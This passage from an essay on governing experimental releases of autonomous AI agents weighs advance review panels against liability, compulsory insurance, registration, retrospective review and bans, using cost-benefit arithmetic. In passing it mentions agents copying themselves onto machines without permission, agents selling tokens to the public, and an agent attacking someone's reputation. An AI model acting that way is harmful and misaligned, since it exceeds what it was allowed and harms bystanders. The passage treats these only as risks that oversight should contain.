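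A panel could collect better evidence by choosing at random which low-risk proposals get a review and which only enter a registry. By the usual statistical standards, it would need about 1,140 releases in each group to detect a fall in serious incidents from 4% of releases to 2%. The ESR took about five years to review 160 proposals, and a trial that enrolled releases at that pace would last about 70 years. Minor problems are more common and so easier to study. About 80 releases in each group would be enough to detect a fall in complaints from 40% of releases to 20%.

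### When does review pay for itself?

A review is worth its cost if

r × L > C

where L is the loss that outsiders can expect without it, r is the share of that loss the review prevents, and C is its cost, including delay. Nobody knows r, but the formula gives the smallest r that would justify a review.

Suppose there is an even chance that the start-up's token buyers lose their whole $800,000. Then L, the expected loss, is $400,000. If seven panel members spend six hours each and the start-up spends 40 hours, the review costs $8,200 at $100 an hour. A month's delay might add $20,000 in salaries, for a total of $28,200. To cover its cost, the review would have to prevent only about 7% of the expected loss, which seems a modest requirement.

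If Tally, by contrast, sold 20 guides at $39 each and every buyer wanted a refund, the loss would be $780. Even a five-hour review costing $500 would have to prevent 64% of that loss to break even. This calculation omits harms without a price, such as an attack on someone's reputation, so it understates the value of checking what an agent may publish. Even so, small, supervised projects should probably have very little paperwork.

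Displacement can reverse the result. Count the harm without any review requirement as 1. Suppose a share d of operators respond to the requirement by going into hiding, where their experiments become m times as harmful because nobody can find or stop them. The total harm is then

(1 − d)(1 − r) + dm

As an invented example, if review prevents 30% of an experiment's harm and hiding the experiment doubles its harm, the requirement does more harm than good once about 23% of operators hide. If review prevents only 5%, that threshold falls to just under 5%. A weak review with a long form is therefore a bad combination, because it prevents little harm and gives operators a reason to hide. It also matters which operators hide, since the most dangerous ones have the most to gain from hiding.

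### Alternatives to approval in advance

Courts could hold operators liable for the harm their agents cause, which would not delay projects or burden harmless ones. But someone has to identify the operator first, and few people will sue over $39. Small operators can also put far more at risk than they own, as the start-up would with its tokens, so the threat of a lawsuit gives them too little reason to be careful.

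Lawmakers may also weaken liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A panel's approval should not give operators similar protection. Operators know more about their agents than the panel does, and liability gives them a reason to share what they know.

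Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims even if the operator had none, and an insurer might require safeguards before covering a release. But insurers need data to set a price. Judging by OpenLife's record, the start-up's release could cause anywhere from zero to about seven serious incidents, so at $5,000 per claim, a fair premium could be anything from nothing to about $35,000. Until insurers know more, a deposit is simpler for most small releases. Insurers also have no financial reason to prevent annoyance that never leads to a claim.

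Operators of agents could be required to register without needing a committee's approval, which would avoid delays and disputes over the committee's judgment. New York's RAISE Act is a useful model. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement, which names its owners and three contacts. It must renew the statement every two years. An operator of agents could file a much shorter statement in an hour, and victims would know whom to call.

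Registration gives little protection against risks that are already public. Spore.fun's buyers bought the tokens despite a public warning. Registration would have helped Shambaugh more, because he did not know whom to contact.

**Retrospective review.** Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that review before a study has become a box-ticking exercise for some researchers and cannot cover everything that matters ethically. They propose adding a second review after the study. This suits release experiments well because agents can leave complete logs. A reviewer could compare what the operator promised with what the agents did, and later panels could learn from real cases. The review would come too late to protect the first people harmed, and would depend on operators keeping the logs and handing them over.

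Some releases may be dangerous enough to ban outright, perhaps including agents that copy themselves onto machines without the owners' permission and experiments that fund themselves by selling tokens to the public. A ban treats everyone alike and takes no committee time. Infrastructure companies can also apply it without judging anyone's research. For example, a token site can block an agent from launching a token more easily than it can decide whether the study behind the launch is worthwhile.

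A ban also stops useful studies, and operators will look for ways around its wording, perhaps by selling "memberships" that buyers can trade like tokens. Lawmakers could allow exceptions for good research, but they would then need a review panel again to decide which research is good.
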